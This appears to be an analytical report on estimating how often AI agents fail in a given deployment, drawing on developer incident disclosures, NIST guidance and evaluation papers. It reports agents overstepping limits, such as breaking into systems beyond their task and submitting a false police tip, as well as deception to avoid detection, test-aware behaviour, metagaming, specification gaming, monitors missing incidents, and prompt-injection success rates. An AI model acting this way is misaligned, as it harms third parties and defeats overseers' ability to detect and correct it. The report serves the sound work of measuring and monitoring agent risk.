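Even the smallest ratio is large. A likely reason is that every agent at AISI had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total consists of runs in which Claude *could* have obtained it. Anthropic does not say how many runs had a live connection. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 4,900 gave an agent a real opportunity to overreach, and that agents took it 20.9% of the time, the rate at which Mythos 5 overreached at AISI. The overall rate would then be about one in 23,400, almost exactly what Anthropic found, so the same agent could produce both figures.

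Later experiments by Anthropic make this explanation more plausible. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that agents could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how much to read into these rates because it has doubts about the set-up. As with OpenAI's designed tasks, the rate can be high in a rare situation and still be tiny overall.

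The two organisations also counted different things. AISI included failed attempts, among them its most serious ones. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, so it would not have counted the refused code at AISI. Experts could check all 122 of AISI's runs, while Anthropic had to rely on an automated search for most of its review.

So the gap is poor evidence that agents behave better at Anthropic than at AISI, particularly as Mythos 5 appears in both counts. The two rates also don't give a sensible range for the invented firm. Over 20,000 runs a year, AISI's rate would mean about 1,640 failures and Anthropic's rate per run would mean fewer than one. Both rates come from exercises in which someone had told the agent to attack a computer system. Anthropic thinks such failures are unlikely in ordinary use, and the invented firm's developers will mostly ask for bug fixes.

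Incidents at different companies can also come from the same weakness in test environments, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent confirmation of a rate. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by one evaluation partner, and Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* identifies the partner in the July cases as Irregular. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let its models reach the internet as well. Fixing a shared weakness may prevent such incidents at both developers.

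### Alerts from ordinary coding work at OpenAI

The count closest to the firm's situation comes from OpenAI. In March 2026, it reported having monitored tens of millions of trajectories from coding agents used inside the company. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, and none triggered one at the highest level. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, one trajectory in every 20,000 to 90,000 triggered a moderate alert. At that rate, the firm would expect at most about one such alert a year.

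Many of the alerts behind that estimate came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which people deliberately provoke misbehaviour. The firm should exclude these from a rate for ordinary work, and add the failures that OpenAI's monitor will have missed. Without both numbers, it can't tell whether the true rate is higher or lower than the estimate. An alert may also be mistaken, and a moderate one could concern something other than deleted data.

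The absence of alerts at the highest level is more informative, because it comes from very large-scale, real coding work. It is good evidence that the most blatant failures were rare in that deployment at that time. It did not show how models would behave in cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face four months later. The firm also can't use it as a rate for its database loss, because a monitor's severity levels, like those in the GPT-5.6 card, don't necessarily reflect the size of the loss.

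### A catalogue without a denominator

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects individual cases instead of estimating a rate. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, grew out of its Frontier Risk Report for February to March 2026. The catalogue lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention.

METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

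The catalogue can't provide a failure rate because METR chose the 44 incidents for their interest and doesn't know how many runs produced them. METR's own evaluations supplied 18, selected from more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating. Companies shared two anonymously, and the other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI post. These counts don't show which developer's agents misbehave more often. Anthropic may have more entries than OpenAI because it had published more cases in enough detail for METR to use.

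The scores are more useful for judging how hard misbehaviour is to spot. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent combined overreach with deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or didn't report.

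The word "knowingly" also excludes much of what worries the firm. If an agent confuses two addresses and clears the live database, it has acted against the user's intention but not deliberately, so the catalogue would leave the incident out, however large the loss.

### The American definition of a control incident

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a common definition of an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines it as an occurrence in which one or more agents "takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these policies, controls or measures to define the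 scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes cases where prompt injection is the primary cause. If the firm's agent empties a directory to make a test pass, that could be a control incident, but if it does so because an attacker hid an instruction in a bug report, the firm has to record the loss somewhere else.

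A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer system or its information. What makes something a control incident is that an AI system is the source. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment can cause a control incident without breaching any computer's security.

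The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An example might be a backup policy stopping the firm's agent from deleting a database. Near-misses are useful to a small firm because they should be more common than losses and can reveal a weakness before it causes one.

Incidents are still difficult to count because the agencies do not set a threshold for "significant" and leave severity scores to future work. They also define an incident as an occurrence involving one or more agents, so a single incident could cover one run or hundreds. Calculating a rate per run requires a count of runs as well as a count of incidents.

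The number of failures counted depends heavily on the threshold for calling something a failure, as a false police tip shows. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

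Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses this kind of behaviour, along with cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or ran commands on a server through a software flaw. Anthropic considers these incidents significantly less severe than the four break-ins and reports them separately. Its total is therefore four if only the break-ins count, and higher if a false statement to the police is significant enough to count.

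### Late discovery and missing reports

Even with an agreed definition, a count includes only the failures that someone has found. Discovery can take months.

| Failure | When it happened | When the organisation found it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| False police tip by Haiku 4.5 | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
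| Unsanctioned actions at AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 |

At the start of July, Anthropic had counted none of these break-ins, although at least two had already happened. Recent months look safer than they were while the search for incidents is still going on. OpenAI was also still adding cases from a review of its own logs in September.

Victims can't be relied on to catch the incidents that developers miss. Anthropic reached two of the organisations in its first three incidents, and neither had noticed the activity. The Philadelphia police had received the false tip, but their system had flagged it as spam. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the police learned what it was on 7 October, nine days after Anthropic had found it. AISI discovered its incident quickly because its security team's general monitoring picked up unusual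 data leaving a test machine, but nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran.

A developer that searches harder for failures will tend to report more of them. Anthropic began its review only because of what had happened at OpenAI, so without the Hugging Face break-in it might still be reporting none. A company that reports few incidents may therefore be safer than others, or it may not have looked for them.

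An automated search can also miss failures. Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned Anthropic most, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A search can therefore find most failures and still miss the worst one, which is a serious problem if the count is used to estimate losses.

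Some failures are known inside a company but never reach the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that an outside group, Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been using the wiki to share answers during a research task. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that OpenAI chose not to disclose the episode until Reuters made it public. OpenAI responded that AI developers still lack a clear standard for reporting misalignment, especially when it does not resemble a traditional security incident. Whether the 18,000 posts count as one failure or thousands again depends on how a failure is defined.

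The American guidance may bring more cases to light, but it creates no new duty to report them. Companies must follow existing reporting laws, while sharing details specific to control incidents and near-misses is voluntary (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. Eurasia Review notes that the OECD's monitor of AI incidents draws on news reports, which capture only part of what happens, and calls for a standard record of each failure and near-miss. This record would include the agent's assignment, its tools, the boundary it crossed and how people detected it, but not the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong, so even a complete collection would leave the failure rate unknown.

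The firm can avoid some of these problems in its own records. It knows how many times its agent runs, and it can measure how much its search misses by hiding known failures among the trajectories. Suppose a search of 20,000 trajectories finds six unrequested deletions, as well as 12 of 20 examples that a colleague planted. All these figures are invented. The search caught 60% of the planted cases, so a rough estimate of the real number is:

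6 ÷ 0.60 = 10 deletions

The correction is valid only if real deletions are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the colleague planted only obvious mistakes, the firm still won't know how often its search misses an agent that deletes a table and gives a convincing reason.

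## Why do these figures not reduce to one failure rate?

Even a perfect search of the firm's records would give a failure rate only for the work the agent did that year. An agent fails more often in some situations than in others, so its overall rate depends on how often each situation comes up. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each measured a different set of situations, and the firm's agent faces its own set.

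### The mix of tasks

Suppose the firm sorts its runs into kinds of situation. If wᵢ is the share of runs in situation i and fᵢ is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is a weighted average:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N

A hypothetical model deletes data without permission once in 100,000 routine edits and once in 200 clean-up tasks, such as removing old files or unused tables. The table applies those rates to the firm's 20,000 runs a year, with different amounts of clean-up work. All the figures are invented.

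| Share of clean-up work | Failures a year from routine edits | Failures a year from clean-up | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (20 runs) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| 20% (4,000 runs) | 0.16 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |

The same model's failure rate is about 67 times higher when clean-up makes up 20% of its work than when clean-up is rare. Routine edits cause two-thirds of the failures when clean-up is rare, but fewer than 1% when it is common.

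Software engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the idea to language models and argues that a claim about reliability has to specify the user, because two people running the same program can meet its faults at different rates. In one of his examples, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who takes nine questions in ten from the easier set would see a score of about 87%, and someone with the opposite mix would see about 59%. The example comes from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which simulated the mixes from benchmarks because no real usage data were available.

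Each kind of situation must also be narrow enough that the tasks in it are about equally difficult. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups tasks this way, using features such as the type of task. If "clean-up" covers both emptying a temporary folder and pruning a live database, its rate of one in 200 is an average across the two, and it will change when the firm does more of one and less of the other.

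OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.4 Thinking card that estimates from representative traffic describe one point in time, because traffic changes over time. In the GPT-5.6 card, it describes its simulation of coding work as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety elsewhere, because outside users do different work.

### Difficult tests and ordinary work

A test made of difficult cases can still be useful to the firm if someone knows how common those cases are in its work. Sol overwrote planted data in 17% of the tasks that contained a trap. If one in 1,000 of the firm's runs contains a similar trap (a share invented for this example), the forecast is 3.4 overwrites a year instead of 3,400. Zhao describes the general method of testing failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then weighting the results to correct for the difference.

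OpenAI does something very roughly similar in its test for gender stereotypes. It chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and it divides the result by 10 before reporting it. The firm would need to divide its trap result by 1,000, and OpenAI has no way of knowing that number.

Without such a correction, a large number of discovered failures may indicate very little about how often a system will fail in use. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

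Counts of agent failures have the same weakness. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search that finds an agent's failures and then builds new tasks around them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the search found 105 failures with one harness, 40 with another and none with a third. The search adapts to what it finds, so these counts do not show that one harness is safer. Huang and colleagues also tested agents on the same set of tasks, with 18 trials per agent, and measured failure rates from 22.2% to 94.4%. That comparison is fairer, but they chose the tasks for how well they distinguish agents, and with only 18 trials, the true rate behind the 22.2% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 45%.

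### What counts as a failure, and out of how many

Developers often count failures per turn, whereas the firm plans its work in runs. Suppose each turn has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure and a run has 50 turns. The chance that a run contains at least one failure is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%, or one run in 200

If failures instead come in bursts of five turns within one run, the same rate per turn gives only one bad run in 1,000. To convert one rate into the other, the firm needs to know how long the runs are and how the failures cluster.

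Longer runs may also be riskier per turn. OpenAI advises people to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work particularly during long runs. An agent can look safe because it gives up early. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps when the agents had no guidance about their tools. A low failure rate from such short runs would not apply to an agent that finishes the job.

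The severity cut-off can matter as much as the unit. Sol's flag rate on OpenAI's internal coding tasks was 0.135% at level 3 or above, but nearly 20% at level 1 or above.

Safeguards complicate the calculation because they may work better in some situations than in others. Suppose the firm adds an approval step that stops 90% of the deletions in clean-up tasks and none of those in routine edits. If clean-up tasks make up 20% of the work, the overall failure rate falls by 89%. If they make up 0.1%, it falls by only 30%, because most failures then come from routine edits. When a developer reports that a safeguard cuts failures by 89%, that figure therefore depends on the developer's mix of tasks as well as on the safeguard.

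### Errors by the automatic grader

Most of these rates depend on a grader, either a program or another language model, to decide what counts as a failure. When real failures are rare, even a good grader can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 100,000 contains a real failure, and the grader catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags one good run in 10,000. It will flag about 11 runs in 100,000, or 11 times the true rate, and fewer than one in ten of those flags will be correct. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning more of its flags are mistaken.

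A grader's rules can also change which model or set-up looks better. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a language model to judge whether answers were refusals, then compared the results with those of a simple keyword search, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings.

For agents, the grader has to check what happened in the environment, and this check is easy to get wrong. Huang and colleagues had a language model build test tasks. In 565 of 1,451 attempts, a reviewer found that an agent could pass without doing the intended work. In 323 attempts, the checker did not test the requested outcome. Huang and colleagues rejected the defective tasks, but a test suite without that review could record an agent's shortcut as a success.

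### The scaffold and its settings

Gringras's main experiment compares the same models inside different scaffolds. He put six models through four safety benchmarks, which covered bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered the questions directly and then inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools
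- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer
- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the results

On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Much of the decline under map-reduce seems to come from the splitting step, which usually left out the options from multiple-choice questions, so the model was answering a different question from the benchmark's.

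The averages don't show how much models differ. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with map-reduce, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Even the direction of the change depends on the model, so a firm can't correct a published score by applying a standard adjustment for its scaffold.

Attacks on agents show a smaller but similar effect. In *ClawSafety* (2026), prompt injections against Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in the OpenClaw scaffold and 48.6% in Nanobot. The 40.0% is also an average of three equally weighted channels. Attacks succeeded 55% of the time through skill files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task, 45% through email and 20% through web pages, so an agent that reads only web pages would face half the overall rate. Some scaffolds have a much larger effect on abuse, which is a different problem.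 *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that certain scientific harnesses sharply raised compliance with harmful requests, while others left it unchanged.

However, the scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes in Gringras's data, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. *ClawsBench* found that the rates of unsafe actions in two popular coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, were within 3 percentage points of the rate in OpenClaw. Google's Gemini CLI differed more, which *ClawsBench* traced to a "fail-open" design, in which an action can go ahead when the check on it fails. For a firm with an ordinary scaffold, the choice of tasks may therefore matter more than the choice of scaffold.

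However, that reassurance applies only to common failures. Gringras treated two scaffolds as equivalent if they differed by less than 2 percentage points (2,000 in 100,000). The firm's rate with little clean-up work is 1.5 in 100,000, so a scaffold could multiply it a hundredfold and still count as equivalent. His benchmarks also grade answers to questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such answers are a poor guide to agents, which receive different inputs and can take far more kinds of action.

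Settings within the scaffold, such as reasoning effort, also matter. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at the highest reasoning setting but safety evaluations at the lowest, to reflect most ordinary use. Those safety evaluations therefore do not cover a coding agent that reasons at length. The difference may be modest. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes in their tasks only slightly more often when they reasoned more, although the effect varied considerably between models.

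### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. In the simplest case, it recognises a share q of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at its usual rate f in the rest:

measured rate = (1 − q) × f

If a model recognises 60% of tests and never fails those, but fails 5% of the rest, the measured failure rate will be 2%. In real work that it doesn't mistake for a test, the rate will be 5%. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.05%, a hundredth of the real rate.

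A test that looks artificial could make an agent seem either safer or more reckless than it is. OpenAI points out in the GPT-5.6 card that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. Claude's apparent belief that it was in a simulation played a part in the break-ins that Anthropic reported.

To look for this problem, OpenAI uses another model to check the agent's written reasoning for "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. Sol metagamed somewhat more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, and especially on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found almost no metagaming in deployment simulation. Failure rates in designed tests and replayed conversations can therefore differ partly because the model suspects it is being tested, as well as because the tasks differ in difficulty.

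A model's written remarks about being tested are a poor measure of q. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found written awareness of alignment tests in 16% of Sol's samples, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Sol may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise them without writing that it does. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the system card cautions against taking the fall as good news. The specification-gaming study found very little written awareness in its tests and treats the count as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

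*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the models' internals and found that all of them distinguished evaluation from deployment in at least some layers. This does not prove that the models act on the distinction, and nobody yet has a reliable way to turn the rate at which models write that they suspect an evaluation into a correction for the firm.

### When a single score is enough

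Many uses of a test do not require knowing the failure rate in any particular deployment. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, give the example of a developer who changes a model and wants to know whether anything has broken. If the tasks, scaffold and grader stay the same, a sudden drop in the score is a warning, however high or low the score was before. OpenAI can re-run its trap tasks after each round of training without knowing how often customers encounter such traps.

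A single score can also help a buyer choose between models. At the security company Snyk, Hofer, Fischer and Baader, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, accept that risk depends on the deployment, and define a model's risk as that of the agents built on it, aggregated over a representative set of deployments. They use four: a chatbot, a coding agent, a human-resources agent and a personal assistant. Each has fixed tools, data and instructions, so only the model changes. An automated attacker then tries to make the agent do something harmful, and each of the attacker's goals receives a score:

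risk = 1000 × min(2.5 × attack success rate, 1) × impact ÷ 9

Impact runs from 0 to 9, and Snyk rounds the result up. Snyk multiplies the success rate by 2.5 because a real attacker can keep trying, so any rate of 40% or more counts as full likelihood. Snyk then combines the scores for all the goals into one number, giving extra weight to the worst.

Every model faces the same tests, as in Gray Swan's tracker. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 83, GPT-5.5 92, GPT-5.2 136 and GPT-5 221, where lower is better. Hofer and colleagues argue that the ranking holds under the same conditions, even if a stronger attacker would raise every score.

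Snyk also acknowledges that its score can hide differences between risks. A goal with impact 8 that attackers achieve 10% of the time scores 223, the same as a goal with impact 2 that they achieve every time. Snyk does not yet report the uncertainty, so the gap between 83 and 92 may be due to chance. Because the tests mostly require an attacker, the score also leaves out the errors and overreach that could lead the firm's agent to delete data on its own.

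The ranking can also change with the buyer's priorities. GPT-5.2 has a much better overall score than GPT-5, but a worse score for gender bias (334 against 294). A company that wants a model to screen job applications might reasonably prefer GPT-5, even though Snyk ranks it lower.

The same reversal can happen with deletions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the firm is choosing between model A from the earlier example and model B, which is worse at routine edits but better at clean-up.

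| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in routine edits | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Failure rate in clean-up tasks | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Overall, with 0.1% clean-up work | 1.5 in 100,000 | 5.1 in 100,000 |
| Overall, with 20% clean-up work | 101 in 100,000 | 24 in 100,000 |

Model A is safer if clean-up makes up less than about 1% of the work, and model B is safer above that. If B had the lower failure rate in both kinds of task, it would be safer with any mix, and a single score would rank the two correctly for everyone. A ranking is therefore most trustworthy when one model has the lower rate in every category, which a buyer can check only if the evaluator publishes results by category.

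Changing the scaffold can also reverse a ranking, at least for coding success. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four specially trained open models on the same set of software bugs. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 came first in Claude Code, where it fixed 50.8% of the bugs, and last in the minimal scaffold mini-swe-agent, where it fixed 15.6%. They did not measure misbehaviour, so this shows only that such reversals are possible. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score across his own benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show whether a combined score is worthless or very good.

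Even a real improvement in the score may not reduce the number of failures. Suppose a new version halves model A's failure rate in both kinds of task, and the firm's developers trust it enough to raise clean-up work from 5% to 15% of its tasks. The overall failure rate then rises by almost half, from 26 to 38 in 100,000.

### What a developer would have to publish

In Zhao's example of a complete claim, a company accepts a named version of a customer-support system, for a described group of customers, only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a failure of severity 3 or higher. The threshold is hypothetical, but the claim includes the users, version, unit, severity and uncertainty. A developer can't write such a claim for every customer, but it could publish the parts that customers need to work out their own rates.

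| What to publish | Why the firm needs it |
|---|---|
| Failure rates for each kind of task, with a description of the tasks | To apply its own shares of routine and clean-up work |
| The number of failures and the number of opportunities, not only a percentage | To tell a precise rate from a lucky one |
| The unit of count, the length of the runs and how failures cluster | To convert a rate per turn into a rate per run |
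| Rates at each severity level, with what the agent destroyed or exposed | To pick out lost data from milder misbehaviour |
| Rates with each safeguard on and off, for each kind of task | To match the safeguards it uses |
| The model version, scaffold, instructions, permissions and reasoning setting | To see how far its own set-up differs |
| For attacks, the channel, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts | To leave out channels that its agent does not read |
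| The grader's misses and false alarms | To correct the count |
| How often the model showed signs of suspecting a test | To judge which rates may be too low or too high |

The shares have to come from the firm, but they are much easier to measure than the failures. Suppose the firm looks through two weeks of records, about 800 runs, and finds 24 clean-up tasks, or 3%. With model A's two rates, the overall rate is:

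0.97 × 0.00001 + 0.03 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00016

This is about three deletions a year. The 800 runs would probably include no deletions, but they are enough to estimate the share of clean-up work at between about 2% and 4.4%. That range is narrow enough for a useful first estimate if the published rates apply to the firm's agent.

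## How can the likelihood of a rare failure be estimated for one deployment?

The estimate of about three deletions a year relies on failure rates that others measured. The firm can also count failures in its own runs. Suppose its agent attempts 2,000 ordinary tasks on disposable copies of the firm's data, someone checks every trajectory, and the agent never deletes data that the firm wanted to keep. Like all the firm's figures, this pilot is invented. It shows that such deletions are uncommon, but the firm plans 20,000 runs a year and needs to know how often they would happen.

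### What a clean pilot rules out

If every run has the same chance p of a deletion and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean pilot becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the firm's pilot, it gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which would still mean about 30 deletions in 20,000 runs.

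| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Deletions the bound allows in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 30 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |

The firm would need 15 years to complete the runs in the last row. It would need six million clean runs, or 300 years of use, to show that its agent destroys the customer database in fewer than one run in two million.

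The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one deletion and 6.3 after two, so one deletion in the pilot would have put the bound at 0.24%. The bound also rises if the firm's search misses deletions. If the search finds only 60% of them, as in the earlier test with planted examples, 2,000 apparently clean runs count as only 1,200, and the bound is 0.25%.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess rather than a bound. It adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, which here gives a failure rate of 1 in 2,002, or about ten deletions a year. The rule assumes that, before the pilot, a failure rate of 90% was as plausible as one of 0.01%. A firm wouldn't buy an agent it thought might delete data in 90% of runs, so ten a year is probably too high. After a pilot with no failures, the best guess depends heavily on what the firm believed beforehand.

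Published results that report zero failures need the same treatment. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a model trained against scheming. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 1 in 930.

### How a failure can miss the pilot and turn up in the year

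The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of runs, as it does with the number of turns. For n independent runs, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure in each run. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the firm has an 86% chance of at least one deletion in 20,000 runs. The chance of at least one in its 2,000-run pilot was only 18%.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a formula for the combination that should worry the firm most, in which the test misses a failure that later occurs in use. They write ε for the share of inputs that belong to some rare, high-risk kind, m for the number of inputs tested and N for the number in deployment:

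(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

The first factor is the chance that the test contains no such input, and the second is the chance that the deployment contains at least one. If 1 in 10,000 of the firm's runs end in a deletion (ε = 0.0001), the product is 0.819 × 0.865, or about 71%.

| True rate | Pilot finds nothing | At least one deletion in the year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.5% | over 99.9% | 13.5% |
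| 1 in 10,000 | 81.9% | 86.5% | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.0% | 18.1% | 17.8% |

A more common failure would probably show up in the pilot, and a much rarer one would probably not occur all year. For this pilot, the chance of a clean result followed by a deletion during the year is highest at a failure rate of about 1 in 8,300, so 1 in 10,000 is close to the worst case. At 1 in 10,000, that chance is 71% before the pilot starts. Once the pilot has come back clean, the chance of a deletion during the year is 86%.

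A pilot would need 30,000 runs, more than the firm plans for the whole year, to have a 95% chance of catching a failure this rare.

### Runs that fail together

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but the firm's runs share a model, standing instructions and often the same code, so whatever makes one run fail can make others fail too.

Suppose the pilot consisted of 40 tasks, each attempted 50 times. If the task alone determined whether the agent deleted anything, the agent would fail in all 50 attempts at a task or in none of them. The firm would then have 40 independent observations instead of 2,000, and the bound would be 3/40, or 7.5%. In practice, attempts at the same task can have different outcomes, so the right bound lies between 0.15% and 7.5%. Running 2,000 different tasks once each is better than repeating 40 tasks.

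In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) are careful not to treat repeated conditions as independent trials. Their main experiment has 393,216 episodes, played by simple programs instead of language models. Many episodes share the same random seed, the number that determines how a task is generated, so they calculate their uncertainty by resampling the 256 seeds.

Shared causes also concentrate failures into fewer years. At 1 in 10,000, the firm expects two deletions a year on average. Suppose they come in bursts of ten, because a wrong path in a shared settings file affects every run until somebody corrects it. A burst occurs once every five years on average. The chance of any deletion in a given year falls from 86% to 18%, but each burst leaves the firm with ten deletions to deal with.

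### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

Counting failures also loses information about near misses. A run in which the agent nearly deleted a table counts the same as one in which it fixed a typo. Several newer methods recover some of this information from the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to a set of probabilities. Failure therefore depends on chance in two ways, first in whether a risky task comes up and then in whether the model chooses a bad continuation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider a stream of varied queries. They start from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour.

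1. They draw a sample of queries from the same source as those the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, either by sampling many outputs or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular output.
3. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
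5. They extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in n will exceed, where n is the number of queries in deployment.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest task in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing a deletion, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again each time the number of tasks grows tenfold. The riskiest task in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. This forecast can give a warning even if no deletion occurs in the sample.

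To get the risk for the whole stream, Jones and Tong's group replace the single p in the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The simulation takes ordinary probabilities from the sample and extreme ones from the line. The total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky.

Most of the tests by Jones and colleagues involved misuse, namely requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Forecasts of the risk over the whole stream, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That error is large, but a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 300.

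They also tested for misaligned actions, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model answered questions with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

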